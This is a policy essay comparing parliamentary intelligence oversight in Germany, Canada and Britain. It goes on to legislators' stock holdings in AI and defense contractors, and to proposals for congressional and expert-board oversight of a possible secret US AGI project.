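Members of Germany's parliamentary intelligence oversight panel may not normally discuss what they learn, but two-thirds of those present can vote to publish an assessment of a particular matter, and any member may then publish a dissent. The Bundestag's *PKGr sieht Vorwürfe gegen Hanning mit „größter Besorgnis“* (2026) reports that the panel published one in October 2026 on the allegations against August Hanning, a former BND president under federal criminal investigation. Agreement was probably easy in this case, because Hanning had left the BND in 2005 and no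 party had much reason to protect him.

The chair used to rotate between the governing majority and the opposition. Clemens Binninger, a Christian Democrat from the governing coalition, held it in 2014 and 2016, and André Hahn of the opposition Left party held it in 2015. Since 2016 the governing parties have kept the chair and the opposition has had the deputy's post. In June 2025 the Christian Democrats and their Bavarian allies picked Marc Henrichmann as chair with 177 of 183 votes, according to their group's *Wahlergebnisse Fraktionssitzung* (2025), weeks before the Bundestag elected the panel.

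Rotation guaranteed the opposition a turn as chair whatever the election result, and no American committee has such a guarantee. But a year is short for a serious investigation, and the next chair could abandon it.

### Who can win a seat on the German panel

The 2009 statute in GUARDINT's collection requires a nominee to win the votes of a majority of all Bundestag members to join the panel. With 630 members, that means 316 votes, so being absent or abstaining has the same effect as voting no. The coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats that took office in 2025 began with 328 seats, enough to elect or reject any nominee without other parties' votes.

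The Bundestag set the panel's size at nine that June. The nominations listed in the Bundestag's *Wahl der Mitglieder des Parlamentarischen Kontrollgremiums gemäß Artikel 45d des Grundgesetzes* (2025) would have given the coalition five seats and the opposition four, but only six nominees were elected. Das Parlament, the Bundestag's newspaper, reported that the candidates of the Left and of the AfD, a far-right party and the largest in opposition, had failed to get a majority. The opposition held 48 percent of the Bundestag's seats but only one of the six filled seats on the panel, held by Konstantin von Notz of the Greens.

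This makes the panel's other rules much less useful. The five coalition members can decide by themselves whether to publish an assessment, and von Notz can publish a dissent only after they agree to publish the assessment.

The argument for keeping the AfD out is about security. The domestic intelligence agency is monitoring the party as a suspected extremist group, and in 2025 a court convicted a former aide to one of the AfD's leading politicians of spying for China. In *Wenn die Beobachteten ihre Beobachter kontrollieren* ("When the observed control their observers"), the Greens in Saxony-Anhalt's state parliament warn that giving the AfD access to sensitive data would have international consequences. If foreign agencies came to expect leaks, they might share less with Germany.

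These risks are real, but accepting the argument also gives an intelligence agency influence over who oversees it. The agency decides which parties to observe, and the majority can then cite that decision to justify keeping those parties off the panel. A party under surveillance also has an unusually strong motive to look for abuses of surveillance.

Excluding the Left is much harder to justify on security grounds. The party had a seat on the panel in every term from 2005, and Hahn chaired the panel for a year. Christian Democrats had objected to its nominee, Heidi Reichinnek, as too radical. A majority that can vote to reject nominees as security risks can also use that vote to keep critics off the panel.

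Ideas about who is a risk also change. In the 1980s the Bundestag kept the Greens off the small body that approved the agencies' secret budgets. In 1986, with two judges dissenting, the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the exclusion on the ground that the need for secrecy could justify it. A generation later von Notz, a Green, chaired the oversight panel.

German courts have mostly continued to side with majorities. In July 2024 Bavaria's constitutional court rejected the AfD's claim to a seat on that state's panel, but it also held that a majority may not abuse its right to vote nominees down and that the opposition must be adequately represented (Bayerischer Verfassungsgerichtshof, 2024). Two months later, in a related dispute, the federal court rejected the AfD's complaints about the election and removal of committee chairs (Bundesverfassungsgericht, *Unsuccessful Organstreit application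 by the AfD parliamentary group in the German Bundestag*, 2024). Das Parlament reported that the federal court also refused to restore Hahn, who had lost his place when the Left's parliamentary group broke up. His seat went to the Christian Democrats.

The Bavarian standard seems sensible but is vague. If one member in six is adequate representation, the standard doesn't protect much. The Bundestag could instead guarantee each party its share of seats while allowing a large majority to reject a particular nominee for stated security reasons. The party would then nominate someone else. This probably wouldn't satisfy people who distrust every possible AfD nominee, but the majority would have to justify rejecting Reichinnek on security grounds or accept her. The dispute continues, and in May 2026 the AfD nominated the same two men again.

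The opposition can also investigate through a committee of inquiry, which can call witnesses and which the Bundestag must set up if a quarter of its members demand it. One such committee spent three years on the Snowden disclosures. A quarter is now 158 members, but the AfD won 152 seats in 2025 and the Greens and the Left together won 149. Neither side can reach 158 alone, and the Greens and the Left refuse to work with the AfD.

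### Canada's committee and its prime minister

Canada's National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians dates from 2017. Its members come from both houses and several parties, but it is not legally a committee of Parliament. The cabinet formally appoints the members and the chair on the prime minister's recommendation, after consultation with other party leaders.

Ministers and the prime minister also control much of the rest. Under the Government of Canada's *National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians Act* (2017), the committee has a right to information from any department, except for cabinet secrets, the identities of sources and information about some active police investigations. A minister can also withhold certain operational details by deciding that disclosure would harm national security. Another part of the Act makes that decision final and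 bars members from challenging it in court, though they can record their dissatisfaction in a report. The committee's staff are public servants. The prime minister can order the committee to remove material from a report, but the published version must then show the extent of the changes and the reasons for them.

The Act requires the committee to publish each year how many times ministers have refused it information or blocked a review. Publishing the count reveals no secrets, and the public could tell from a rising number that something was wrong.

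Opposition parties have not always accepted the committee as independent. In 2021 the House of Commons ordered the government to hand over documents about two scientists dismissed from a high-security laboratory in Winnipeg. The government sent them to the intelligence committee instead, and the Conservative leader, Erin O'Toole, withdrew his party's members in protest. A chair who might join the cabinet also has a reason to stay on good terms with the prime minister, who chooses its members. David McGuinty, who led the committee from its creation, left in December 2024 to become public safety minister, responsible for the domestic spy agency he had been overseeing. There is no evidence that he was lenient with the agency as chair.

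### The loss of parliamentary privilege

Legislators in countries with British-style parliaments can normally say anything in the chamber without facing prosecution, a protection known as parliamentary privilege. Section 12 of the Canadian Act removes this privilege from current and former committee members who disclose protected information they learned on the committee. Prosecutors may use a speech in Parliament as evidence. The maximum sentence is 14 years (paNOW, *Supreme Court affirms law that curbs spy watchdog members’ parliamentary privilege*, 2026).

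Ryan Alford, a law professor at Lakehead University, challenged the section because he feared it would stop members from exposing abuses. He argued that Parliament needed a constitutional amendment to limit free speech in its own debates. The trial judge agreed in Fregeau (2022), *Alford v. Canada (Attorney General)*, but Ontario's Court of Appeal unanimously reversed the ruling in 2024.

On May 1, 2026, the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the section by eight votes to one. The Court's *Case in Brief* (2026) explains that the constitution lets Parliament define its own privileges. Justice Malcolm Rowe held for the majority that this includes limiting them, as long as Parliament does not undermine its basic role. He considered the section's limit narrow because it affects only people who choose to join the committee and only what they learn there. The political scientist Emmett Macfarlane welcomed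 the decision with "some relief" in *The Supreme Court preserves parliamentary privilege, and constitutional coherence*.

Justice Suzanne Côté dissented. The ban covers anything that a department is taking steps to protect. According to *Loose lips sink ships* (2026), an article by the Canadian law firm BLG, she thought this invited the executive to decide what legislators may lawfully say. Her objection is especially persuasive for an oversight committee, because a department running an illegal program will take steps to keep it secret, and members who find out about it will then break the law if they tell Parliament.

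Alford took some comfort from the judgment, telling Lakehead University that section 12 had survived only because members volunteer for the committee, and that the judges had recognized no limits on what other legislators can say in Parliament. Those other legislators, however, don't know the secret information that committee members do.

Parliamentary privilege protects British committee members when they speak in the chamber, and the Speech or Debate Clause protects American ones. Few have used this protection to reveal a secret, but the possibility gives them some leverage, as it gave Senator Mark Udall over the interrogation study. Canadian members don't have this protection, so one who hinted at reading out a secret would be threatening to commit a crime.

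### The 2024 report on foreign interference

In June 2024 the Canadian committee published the redacted version of a report on interference by China, India and other states. It criticized the government for responding too slowly. It also described some members of Parliament, without naming them, as "witting or semi-witting" participants in foreign states' efforts.

Opposition members demanded the names. The government refused to release them, and McGuinty said the law prevented him from saying more. Some party leaders then obtained clearance to read the classified version. Elizabeth May of the Greens said she was relieved and had found no list of disloyal colleagues, but Jagmeet Singh of the New Democrats said he was more alarmed than before. Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, declined to seek clearance because he thought reading the secrets would stop him from criticizing the government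 freely.

Marie-Josée Hogue, a judge already leading a public inquiry into foreign interference, took up the question and reported in January 2025 that she had seen no evidence of "traitors" in Parliament conspiring with foreign states, although a few members had behaved in troubling ways. She also found that the committee had stated some of its conclusions more firmly than the intelligence justified.

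The committee was willing to cause trouble, even though a prime minister had chosen its members. But secrecy kept the public from judging whether the accusation was fair, and the accused could not answer it. Adversarial overseers can be wrong, so they need someone who can read the same files and correct them.

### Expert reviewers beside the legislators

All three countries also have expert bodies whose members are not sitting legislators. Canada's is the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, which began work in 2019 under a law summarized in openparliament.ca's *National Security Act, 2017* (2017). It replaced a watchdog that reviewed only the domestic spy agency and took over most of the work of another that reviewed only the signals intelligence agency. It can follow a program into any department, so officials cannot escape review by moving the work to another department, as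 they can in Britain.

The agency's members serve fixed terms of up to five years and can be reappointed once. They can see almost everything except cabinet secrets, and a minister can't refuse them operational details, as one can with the parliamentary committee. They also investigate complaints from the public. Like the committee's members, they are recommended for appointment by the prime minister, but they don't need a party's nomination at the next election, and a cabinet seat isn't a normal next step for them.

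The expert bodies elsewhere have narrower jobs. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, led by a senior judge, reviews surveillance warrants and inspects how agencies use them. In Germany, the G10 Commission decides whether the agencies may intercept particular people's communications. The oversight panel appoints the commission's five members, who need not be legislators. A separate Independent Control Council, staffed by former senior judges and prosecutors, checks the BND's surveillance of foreigners abroad. In *Wie steht es um die parlamentarische Kontrolle von Nachrichtendiensten*, an interview for the civil-liberties group Humanistische Union, von Notz called the whole arrangement relatively complicated.

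Experts can work full time and learn enough to test technical claims, which busy legislators seldom manage. But they mostly ask whether an agency followed the law and used its powers reasonably. They have no authority to cut funding for an unwise program, and voters cannot remove them for missing something. They may also share a profession and an outlook with the agencies' own lawyers. Such a body is probably most useful for giving legislators, including those who don't trust the committee's chair, an independent account of the facts. That works only if the experts must report to the legislature as well as to the ministers whose departments they review.

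| | Britain | Germany | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects members | The prime minister nominates; each house appoints | A majority of all Bundestag members | The cabinet, on the prime minister's recommendation |
| Who chairs | A member elected by the committee | A member from the governing parties, in recent practice | A member chosen by the prime minister |
| Who controls staff | The Cabinet Office employs them; talks on a move continue | The panel directs them; the Bundestag employs them | A secretariat of public servants |
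| Who controls publication | The prime minister can remove material | Two-thirds of members present must agree to publish an assessment | The prime minister can order a revised version |
| Clearest act of defiance | Electing Lewis in 2020 | Publishing criticism of BND spying on allies in 2016 | Reporting in 2024 that some legislators had helped foreign states |

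## Legislators' financial interests in what they oversee

Members of a cleared committee can own shares in companies that work on the secret programs they oversee. American law forbids them from trading on what they learn, but it lets them keep the shares and vote on decisions that will affect their price.

### What the law requires

The STOCK Act of 2012 (Stop Trading on Congressional Knowledge) made clear that members of Congress may not trade on important information that the public doesn't have. They must also report each trade within 30 days of receiving notice of it and within 45 days of the trade, according to ABC News' *House Republicans look to extend stock trading restrictions to president, SCOTUS* (2026). The fine for failing to report is $200, according to the American Council on Science and Health's *The Congressional Stock Portfolio*. Officials rarely enforce the act, as Roll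 Call's *Congressional stock-trading bill passes the House* (2026) notes.

Legislators' transaction reports contain little detail. For example, the Clerk of the House's *Periodic Transaction Report* (2026) for Representative Dan Meuser lists a dependent child's purchase on June 15 of between $15,001 and $50,000 in shares of the rocket company SpaceX. A reader cannot tell from the report what Meuser knew about the company.

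Members of Congress can own and trade a stock even when it conflicts with their official duties, as the Campaign Legal Center's *Congressional Stock Trading by the Numbers* (2025) notes. No law requires them to step aside from the decision. Under House rules, members should not vote on matters in which they have a direct financial interest, but the House lets each member judge when that applies. It has traditionally not counted an interest shared with a class of people, such as bank shareholders.

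The law is much stricter for executive officials than for legislators. A criminal statute bars executive officials from taking part in a particular matter that would affect their own finances or those of a spouse or minor child, with an exception for small holdings. A Pentagon official who owned $500,000 in a contractor's shares and helped decide whether to pause its program could go to prison, while a member of Congress with the same shares could vote on the pause.

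That statute doesn't cover the president or vice president. In August, Senator Warren's office (2026) released a letter with questions for President Trump about share purchases made shortly before favorable government announcements, including up to $100,000 of stock in the chip designer AMD. The timing alone doesn't prove that he used inside knowledge.

Congress also holds its aides to a higher standard than its members. Senate rules generally require committee staff to sell substantial holdings that the committee's work could directly affect, unless the Ethics Committee agrees to another arrangement. The Senate Armed Services Committee has long gone further, requiring its aides and the Pentagon nominees it considers to sell their shares in defense contractors, though its senators may keep theirs.

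Legislators have some reason to resist a conflict-of-interest law like the one for officials. An official with a conflict can hand the decision to a colleague, but nobody else can cast a senator's vote, and Congress votes on taxes and budgets that affect almost every investor. These objections are weaker for members of a cleared committee, because a legislator who wants to keep shares that create a conflict can decline the seat.

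### Secret contracts and public portfolios

A reporter can compare a legislator's holdings with their votes on a public program. If the program is secret, the reporter may find out that a legislator owns shares in a company but not that the company has a classified contract. The House Intelligence Committee publishes its members' votes, but with only an unclassified description of what they voted on. A member may know about a contract years before investors do, if investors ever learn of it.

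Richard Burr's stock sales show how much an outsider needs to know to suspect a legislator of trading on nonpublic information. In February 2020, Burr chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, and Congress was receiving briefings on the new coronavirus. On February 13, he and his wife sold shares worth between $628,000 and $1.72 million. The market began to crash about a week later. Burr said he had relied on public news reports. That May, FBI agents seized his phone and he gave up the chair, but the Justice Department closed its investigation without charging him.

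Everyone soon knew about the coronavirus, so reporters could see why the sales looked suspicious. If a chairman sold a contractor's shares after hearing that its secret satellite had failed, outsiders would have no reason to question the sale. Prosecutors who found out might still struggle to bring a case, because the Speech or Debate Clause can keep evidence about a member's committee work out of court and a trial might expose the satellite.

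### Who owns what

At least 106 members of Congress, or their spouses or dependent children, have investments in AI companies or their suppliers, according to Moore and Shaw (2026), in *Congress Is Cashing In on the AI Boom*. They estimated the total value in September at between $82.8 million and $325 million. The range is wide because members report the value of their investments only in broad bands. At least 44 of these members sit on committees that handle legislation on matters such as AI safety, chips or trade with China.

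Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, was on the House Intelligence Committee in 2025 and cochairs his party's House commission on AI. Moore and Shaw put his household's AI industry holdings at between $8.5 million and $38 million, including shares in Microsoft and Nvidia. His office has said that an outside manager makes the trades.

Gil Cisneros, a California Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, made dozens of purchases in 2026 worth up to $1.2 million in companies such as Nvidia, Amazon and AMD. He also traded shares in Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the military. He told NOTUS, a Washington news organization, that his Palantir shares posed no conflict with his positions on immigration because he does not manage his own investments. But he has to file reports on them, so he can easily find out what he owns.

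SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, first sold shares to the public on June 12, 2026. *Family of US Rep. Dan Meuser bought stock in Musk’s SpaceX* (Larreal, 2026) reports that Cisneros and the wife of another committee member, John McGuire, each bought up to $15,000 worth within a week. The Pentagon had just awarded the company contracts worth $4 billion for satellites and $2 billion for networking. A few thousand dollars in a company that large gives a member very little reason to protect any one program, though it still looks bad.

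Some holdings are in private companies. In December 2025 the husband of Lisa McClain, who chairs the House Republican Conference, bought up to $250,000 of stock in xAI, days before the Pentagon announced that it would use the company's AI widely. Larreal reports that McClain has denied that her household's trades were insider trading, arguing that they would have bought far more if they had inside knowledge. Private shares deserve particular attention because a young company may depend on one government contract, and its shareholders often can't sell quickly.

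### Do legislators beat the market?

Early research suggested that members of both chambers timed their investments unusually well. In *Capitol Losses*, Eggers and Hainmueller rejected this after reinterpreting studies of trades from 1985 to 2001 and analyzing trades from 2004 to 2008. They found that members' investment results were mediocre in both periods.

The newest study of Congress as a whole, Chen and Sacerdote's *Capital in the Capitol* (2026), is consistent with them. It covers the trades of all members and their immediate families from 2012 to 2023. On average, their portfolios matched the market at best. Members tended to buy what professional analysts recommended, and to buy when small investors on social media were enthusiastic. They seem to have followed public information, much as ordinary investors do.

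But congressional leaders may be an exception. In *Political Power, Personal Portfolios, and Risks for Corporate Governance*, Wei and Zhou (2025) compare twenty members who traded both before and after becoming party leaders with members who did not become leaders. They matched the pairs on tenure, party, chamber, age and gender, using trades from the mid-1990s to 2021. Before their promotion, the future leaders invested about as badly as their peers. Afterward they outperformed those peers by 47 percentage points a year, according to the full paper, Wei and Zhou's *“Captain Gains” on Capitol Hill* (2025).

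Both results can be right. If leaders were 5 percent of the members who trade, an advantage of 47 points would raise the simple average for all trading members by only 2.35 points, which other members' poor choices could easily cancel out. The figure for leaders is uncertain because it comes from only twenty people, and a few very profitable purchases could account for much of it.

Wei and Zhou also looked for the source of the advantage. Leaders earned more when their party controlled their chamber. Companies whose shares they sold were more likely to face investigations or hearings in the following months. Companies whose shares they bought later won more federal business, including more contracts awarded without competition, and the leader's party became more likely to vote in those companies' interest. The leaders' trades did not predict surprises from outside a company, such as lawsuits,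 which makes it less likely that they were just picking companies that were about to do well anyway.

The study counts as leaders the Speaker, who belongs to the Gang of Eight, and whips and caucus chairs, who do not. It doesn't test whether any leader traded on classified briefings. *Electoral Pressure and Strategic Disclosure of Congressional Trades*, by researchers at Boston College, examined how members time their disclosures and also found that some politicians consistently trade more profitably than their peers.

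Whether members' shares affect their decisions matters more for oversight than whether members invest well. A member who bought a contractor's stock at a bad time still has a reason to keep the contractor's program going, perhaps a stronger one. The findings about contracts and votes are therefore more worrying than those about returns.

### A vote on a contractor's program

Suppose a senator on a cleared committee owns $500,000 of shares in a contractor, and the committee must decide whether to pause the contractor's secret program. The program accounts for a fifth of the company's value, and a pause would eliminate half of that, so the shares would fall by 10 percent and the senator would lose $50,000. If the senator's vote has a 20 percent chance of deciding the matter, voting for the pause costs the senator $10,000 on average.

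If the same $500,000 were in a giant company that gets 0.1 percent of its value from the program, the average cost would be $50. The size of a holding can therefore be a poor guide to how serious the conflict is. Judging the conflict also requires knowing how much the company depends on the program, and for a secret program hardly anyone outside the committee and the agency knows that.

Disclosure lets other people object to a senator's conflict of interest, but the senator can still keep the shares and vote. People also can't object if they don't know that the company works on the secret program. A confidential report to an ethics office whose staff are cleared for the program would help, because they could compare the senator's holdings with a list of contractors.

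Recusal stops a senator with a financial interest in a contractor from voting for personal gain, but it can still help the contractor. If a committee is split nine to eight in favor of pausing the contractor's program, the recusal of one senator who supports the pause could produce a tie, and a motion fails on a tie. Announcing the recusal may also reveal that the company has a secret contract. A recused senator should stay out of briefings and private discussions too, which leaves the committee with one fewer person who understands the program.

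In a blind trust, an independent trustee manages the investments without telling the owner what they are. But the senator knows what went in, and federal law requires the trustee to tell the senator when an original holding is no longer in the trust. Until then, the senator can assume the $500,000 is still in the contractor's shares. A trust with an independent manager but no secrecy rules is a weaker safeguard still, because the owner can see every trade. Quiver Quantitative, a data company, notes that an independent trust manages the portfolio of Representative Ro Khanna, who has led calls for a trading ban. His household's purchases still appear in public reports.

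Selling the shares, or divestment, removes more of the conflict than any other remedy. If the senator puts the $500,000 into a fund that has 5 percent of its money in the contractor, a 10 percent fall in the contractor's shares costs the senator $2,500 instead of $50,000. However, the sale may bring a large tax bill. Executive officials who must sell can usually defer the tax by moving the money into broad funds or government bonds, and Congress could let its own members do the same.

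A senator joining the committee should have to sell any shares in individual companies before the first briefing, because selling them afterward might be insider trading. The rule should cover all such companies, since naming only the program's contractors would reveal who they are. It should also cover shares in private companies and shares held by spouses. If a spouse works for a contractor and is paid in shares, it may be better to give the committee seat to someone else.

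### The trading bills of 2026

Congress spent much of 2026 arguing over a weaker reform. The Stop Insider Trading Act, sponsored by Representative Bryan Steil, a Wisconsin Republican, would ban members, their spouses and their dependent children from buying individual stocks. They could keep stocks they already owned and sell them after giving seven to fourteen days' public notice. Violators would pay the greater of $2,000 or 10 percent of the transaction, plus any gain.

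The senator with $500,000 of a contractor's shares could therefore join the committee, keep the shares and vote on the program. The bill that came out of committee also did not limit shares in private companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *GOP Stock Buying Ban Competes With Bipartisan Deal* (2026). The notice rule could create a new problem, because investors and foreign spies might guess that something had gone wrong if a member of a cleared committee announced a plan to sell a contractor's shares.

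Several rival bills went further:

| Bill | People covered | Shares they already own |
|---|---|---|
| Stop Insider Trading Act, July version | Members, spouses and dependent children | May keep, or sell with notice |
| Restore Trust in Congress Act | Members and their families | Must sell within 90 days of taking office |
| Senator Josh Hawley's bill | Members, the president, the vice president, and their spouses and dependent children | May not own stocks |
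| House Republican bill of December 4 | Members, Supreme Court justices, the president, the vice president, and their spouses and dependent children | Must give at least seven days' notice before selling |

The bipartisan Restore Trust in Congress Act would have let members defer the tax on their sales, according to NOTUS's *House Lawmakers Pass Bill Restricting Congressional Stock Trading*. It stalled after Democratic leaders insisted that any ban also cover the president and vice president. Hawley's bill passed committee in the summer of 2025 but never reached the Senate floor.

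The House passed Steil's bill on July 22 by 232 votes to 198, with 13 Democrats in favor. Republicans had added a photo ID requirement for voters, which Democrats called a "poison pill". Roll Call's *Lawmakers’ stock trading bill falls short in Senate* (2026) reports that a Senate motion to take up the bill failed on September 30, with 53 votes in favor and 47 against, because it needed 60. Some Democrats would probably have opposed the bill even without the voter ID requirement, because it let members keep their stocks.

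Steil tried again after the midterm elections. Republican leaders canceled a vote on December 1 because some of their members thought the new version was too weak. According to Griffiths (2026), in *Congressional Stock Trading Ban Is Back*, the House cleared the way for debate the next day, but the bill then stalled. On December 4, Republicans unveiled the wider version, which they plan to bring to a vote the following week.

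Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker, has promised that in January House Democrats will pass a "comprehensive" ban on stock trading by members. If the ban stops members from selling but doesn't make them sell first, it would prevent insider trading, but a member who arrives with a contractor's shares would have to keep them, and the conflict of interest, until they leave Congress.

### What a trading ban would miss

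A legislator who owns no shares may still need campaign money. By the end of June 2026, the two largest AI political committees had spent at least $44 million on 40 congressional candidates, out of more than $200 million raised, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) reports that Leading the Future, one of the industry's main groups, has received money from investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman.

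A small committee is cheap to influence this way. Spending $2 million on each of the 27 House Intelligence Committee members' races would cost $54 million, about a quarter of what those two groups had raised. The groups might not need to spend it, since members who have watched a colleague lose can imagine the same happening to them.

Groups that want stricter rules for AI are spending money too. Kofsky (2026), in *The AI industry is all in for the 2026 midterms*, reports that even groups funded partly by AI industry leaders disagree about how the government should oversee the technology. The publication Transformer judged that the industry's groups did poorly in November and that groups favoring AI safety did well. Rival donors make it easier for a legislator to defy the companies, at least in public debates.

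They would help less with a secret program. A contractor with its own clearances learns whether the committee has paused its program, and may hear which members were helpful. The contractor's opponents usually don't know that the committee voted, so they can't reward members who voted against the program.

Companies also spend money on lobbying and on contact with staff. Lobbying activity on AI grew by 265 percent in three years, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026). Shaw's *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (2026) describes an industry-funded trip on which a dozen congressional aides met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia and other companies in Texas. Aides on such trips hear mostly from the industry, though they can learn useful things.

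Jobs in a member's district are a more legitimate influence than shareholdings, because voters elect representatives partly to protect their livelihoods. They can still make a committee reluctant to stop a program, as they may have done on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, and members can't remove this conflict by divesting. Party leaders could limit it by giving at most a few seats to members whose states depend on the program, though they would have to know where its secret work takes place.

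Members may also hope to work for a contractor after they leave. Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican who served on the House Intelligence and Armed Services Committees, resigned from Congress in April 2024 and became head of Palantir's defense business that August. His former colleagues can see from his move that such jobs exist. There is no evidence that he did the company favors while in office, and his knowledge of the military would have made him valuable to it anyway.

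Former representatives may not lobby Congress for one year after leaving office, and former senators may not for two years. They may still take a job at a contractor and advise its lobbyists. House rules are stricter about a prospective private job than about stock a member already owns. Members who start negotiating for a private job while in office must tell the Ethics Committee within three business days and recuse themselves from matters where the job creates a conflict.

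The negotiation rule doesn't cover a member who avoids offending a possible employer. A two- or three-year ban on working for contractors after leaving a cleared committee would weaken the incentive to do this, because companies would be less likely to hold a job open that long. It might also discourage some able people from serving, especially those without savings.

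## A committee to oversee a secret AGI project

As of December 2026, no government has acknowledged running a secret AGI project, and private companies still build the leading American models. But U.S. officials review some of those models in secret before release, so Congress already faces part of the oversight problem.

### Secret reviews of unreleased models

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a classified process for measuring how dangerous AI models could be in cyberattacks. According to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after consulting other officials. Developers can choose to give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before trusted partners get it. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order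 Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

Officials had until August 1 to design this voluntary framework (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). They still had not released it in October, when two Democratic senators asked how much the industry had influenced it (Gold, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, 2026).

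In practice the reviews seem stricter than the order. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". The companies may be complying voluntarily, but outsiders cannot tell how free they are to refuse.

For months, officials and AI companies also kept secret unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, which affects nearly everyone who uses the internet. Starting in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests AI, about the progress. The administration asked the companies to pause the work, but it is unclear whether all of them did.

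On December 2, the NSA and two other federal offices told the public that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that each had found mathematical weaknesses. They said they had consulted the government on "what to disclose and when" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*).

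None of these three accounts names a legislator who knew earlier, so it is unclear whether even the Gang of Eight did. Officials could argue that they had no duty to tell the intelligence committees, because testing a company's product is not an intelligence activity. If they told nobody in Congress, a few companies and agencies spent months deciding among themselves what to do about the weaknesses. Officials may instead have told the committees' leaders, who could not have said so.

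### What members of Congress have asked for

Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, requested a classified briefing for all senators in September. According to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026), he wanted officials to explain how they were testing powerful models, restricting technology transfers to China and preparing for cyberattacks that use AI. It is unclear whether they agreed to the briefing. Schumer belongs to the Gang of Eight, so he could have asked for a private briefing and kept what he learned to himself, but requesting one for the whole Senate was better for oversight.

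Other senators looked elsewhere for information or asked the White House to seek it. Bernie Sanders planned his own bipartisan briefing on what he called AI's "extraordinary dangers" (Curi, 2026, *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*). Todd Young, a Republican, asked for formal talks between the National Security Council and AI developers (Gold, 2026, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*).

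Two Democrats have proposed new committees. On November 19, John Hickenlooper wrote to Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, who are competing to become majority leader. He suggested creating a Senate select committee on AI and considering a ban on AI systems that improve themselves (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Van Hollen answered with a plan for a bipartisan joint committee and stronger oversight by existing committees (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

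Hickenlooper wanted his committee to have "power and resources", but did not say who would pick its members or which secrets they could read. He also hoped the committee would show voters that Democrats could be trusted on AI. That motive could make Democrats press a Republican president hard and then lose interest if their own candidate wins in 2028.

Whoever oversees AI will have to deal with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump put him in charge of a task force called the Super Intelligence Force in October, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). If the House Intelligence Committee held files on an AGI project, its rule would require it to consult Clayton, the administration's chief AI official, about which other representatives should read them.

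### Arguments over nationalizing AI

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The same year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* that the government would start some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He doubted that companies could protect AGI from foreign spies. The leaders of a single project could also pause at signs of danger without worrying that a less careful American company would overtake them.

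Opponents think a national project would make the world more dangerous. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that such a project would provoke China into sabotage or worse. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organization, argued in 2024 that merging the leading Western efforts would probably do harm, mainly by giving too few people too much power.

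Congress might not get to settle this argument before a project starts. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the Defense Production Act lets a president control the distribution of materials and require companies to accept defense contracts. A president who used it to monopolize computing power could end private development without formally taking over a company. People dispute whether this would work without approval from Congress or the courts, but a president who tried it could have a project running before the first committee vote.

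### A board of experts

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on nationalization and asks how to make a government project safer. She mainly proposes a civilian board of technical experts, which Congress would empower to approve or forbid the training of larger models and their use inside the project. One example she draws on is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president nominates its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party.

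The project would need approval from a supermajority of the board at several checkpoints, including before training starts and before staff use a new model for research. At each one, engineers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe enough. Any employee could halt a training run immediately, but keeping it halted would require approval from increasingly senior people and eventually the board.

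The design guards against some kinds of capture. Hastings-Woodhouse expects a project's incentives to favor people who make less cautious assessments, so she separates the people who estimate the risks from those who manage them. She would also keep the office that tracks China's progress separate from the builders, because they would have a reason to exaggerate that progress. Employees could dissent anonymously through a representative, and a special inspector general could audit the project.

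Her design does much less to stop the board itself from being won over by the project. Its members would have the same access as contractors on the site. They would also share responsibility for each model they approved, and that kind of shared responsibility helped tie the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to its program. Presidents can also try to remove board members. In June 2025, Trump fired a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, another body her design draws on.

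Hastings-Woodhouse's paper doesn't include a role for a cleared committee, and it leaves concentration of power out of scope. The Pentagon's inspector general already reports to Congress every six months, which would help if the Pentagon ran the project. But someone in Congress would still need to read the secret parts of those reports and ask whether the board was doing its job.

### How AGI would differ from earlier programs

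An AGI project could change faster than a committee can learn. Senator Bob Graham thought members needed about four years to master the basics of intelligence. A project that finished a new model every four months would finish twelve in that time. The Senate's interrogation study took more than five years from the first vote to publication. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that if AI systems made development 30 times faster, overseers might need 30 times as many hours for review. She wants a hard limit on the speed-up.

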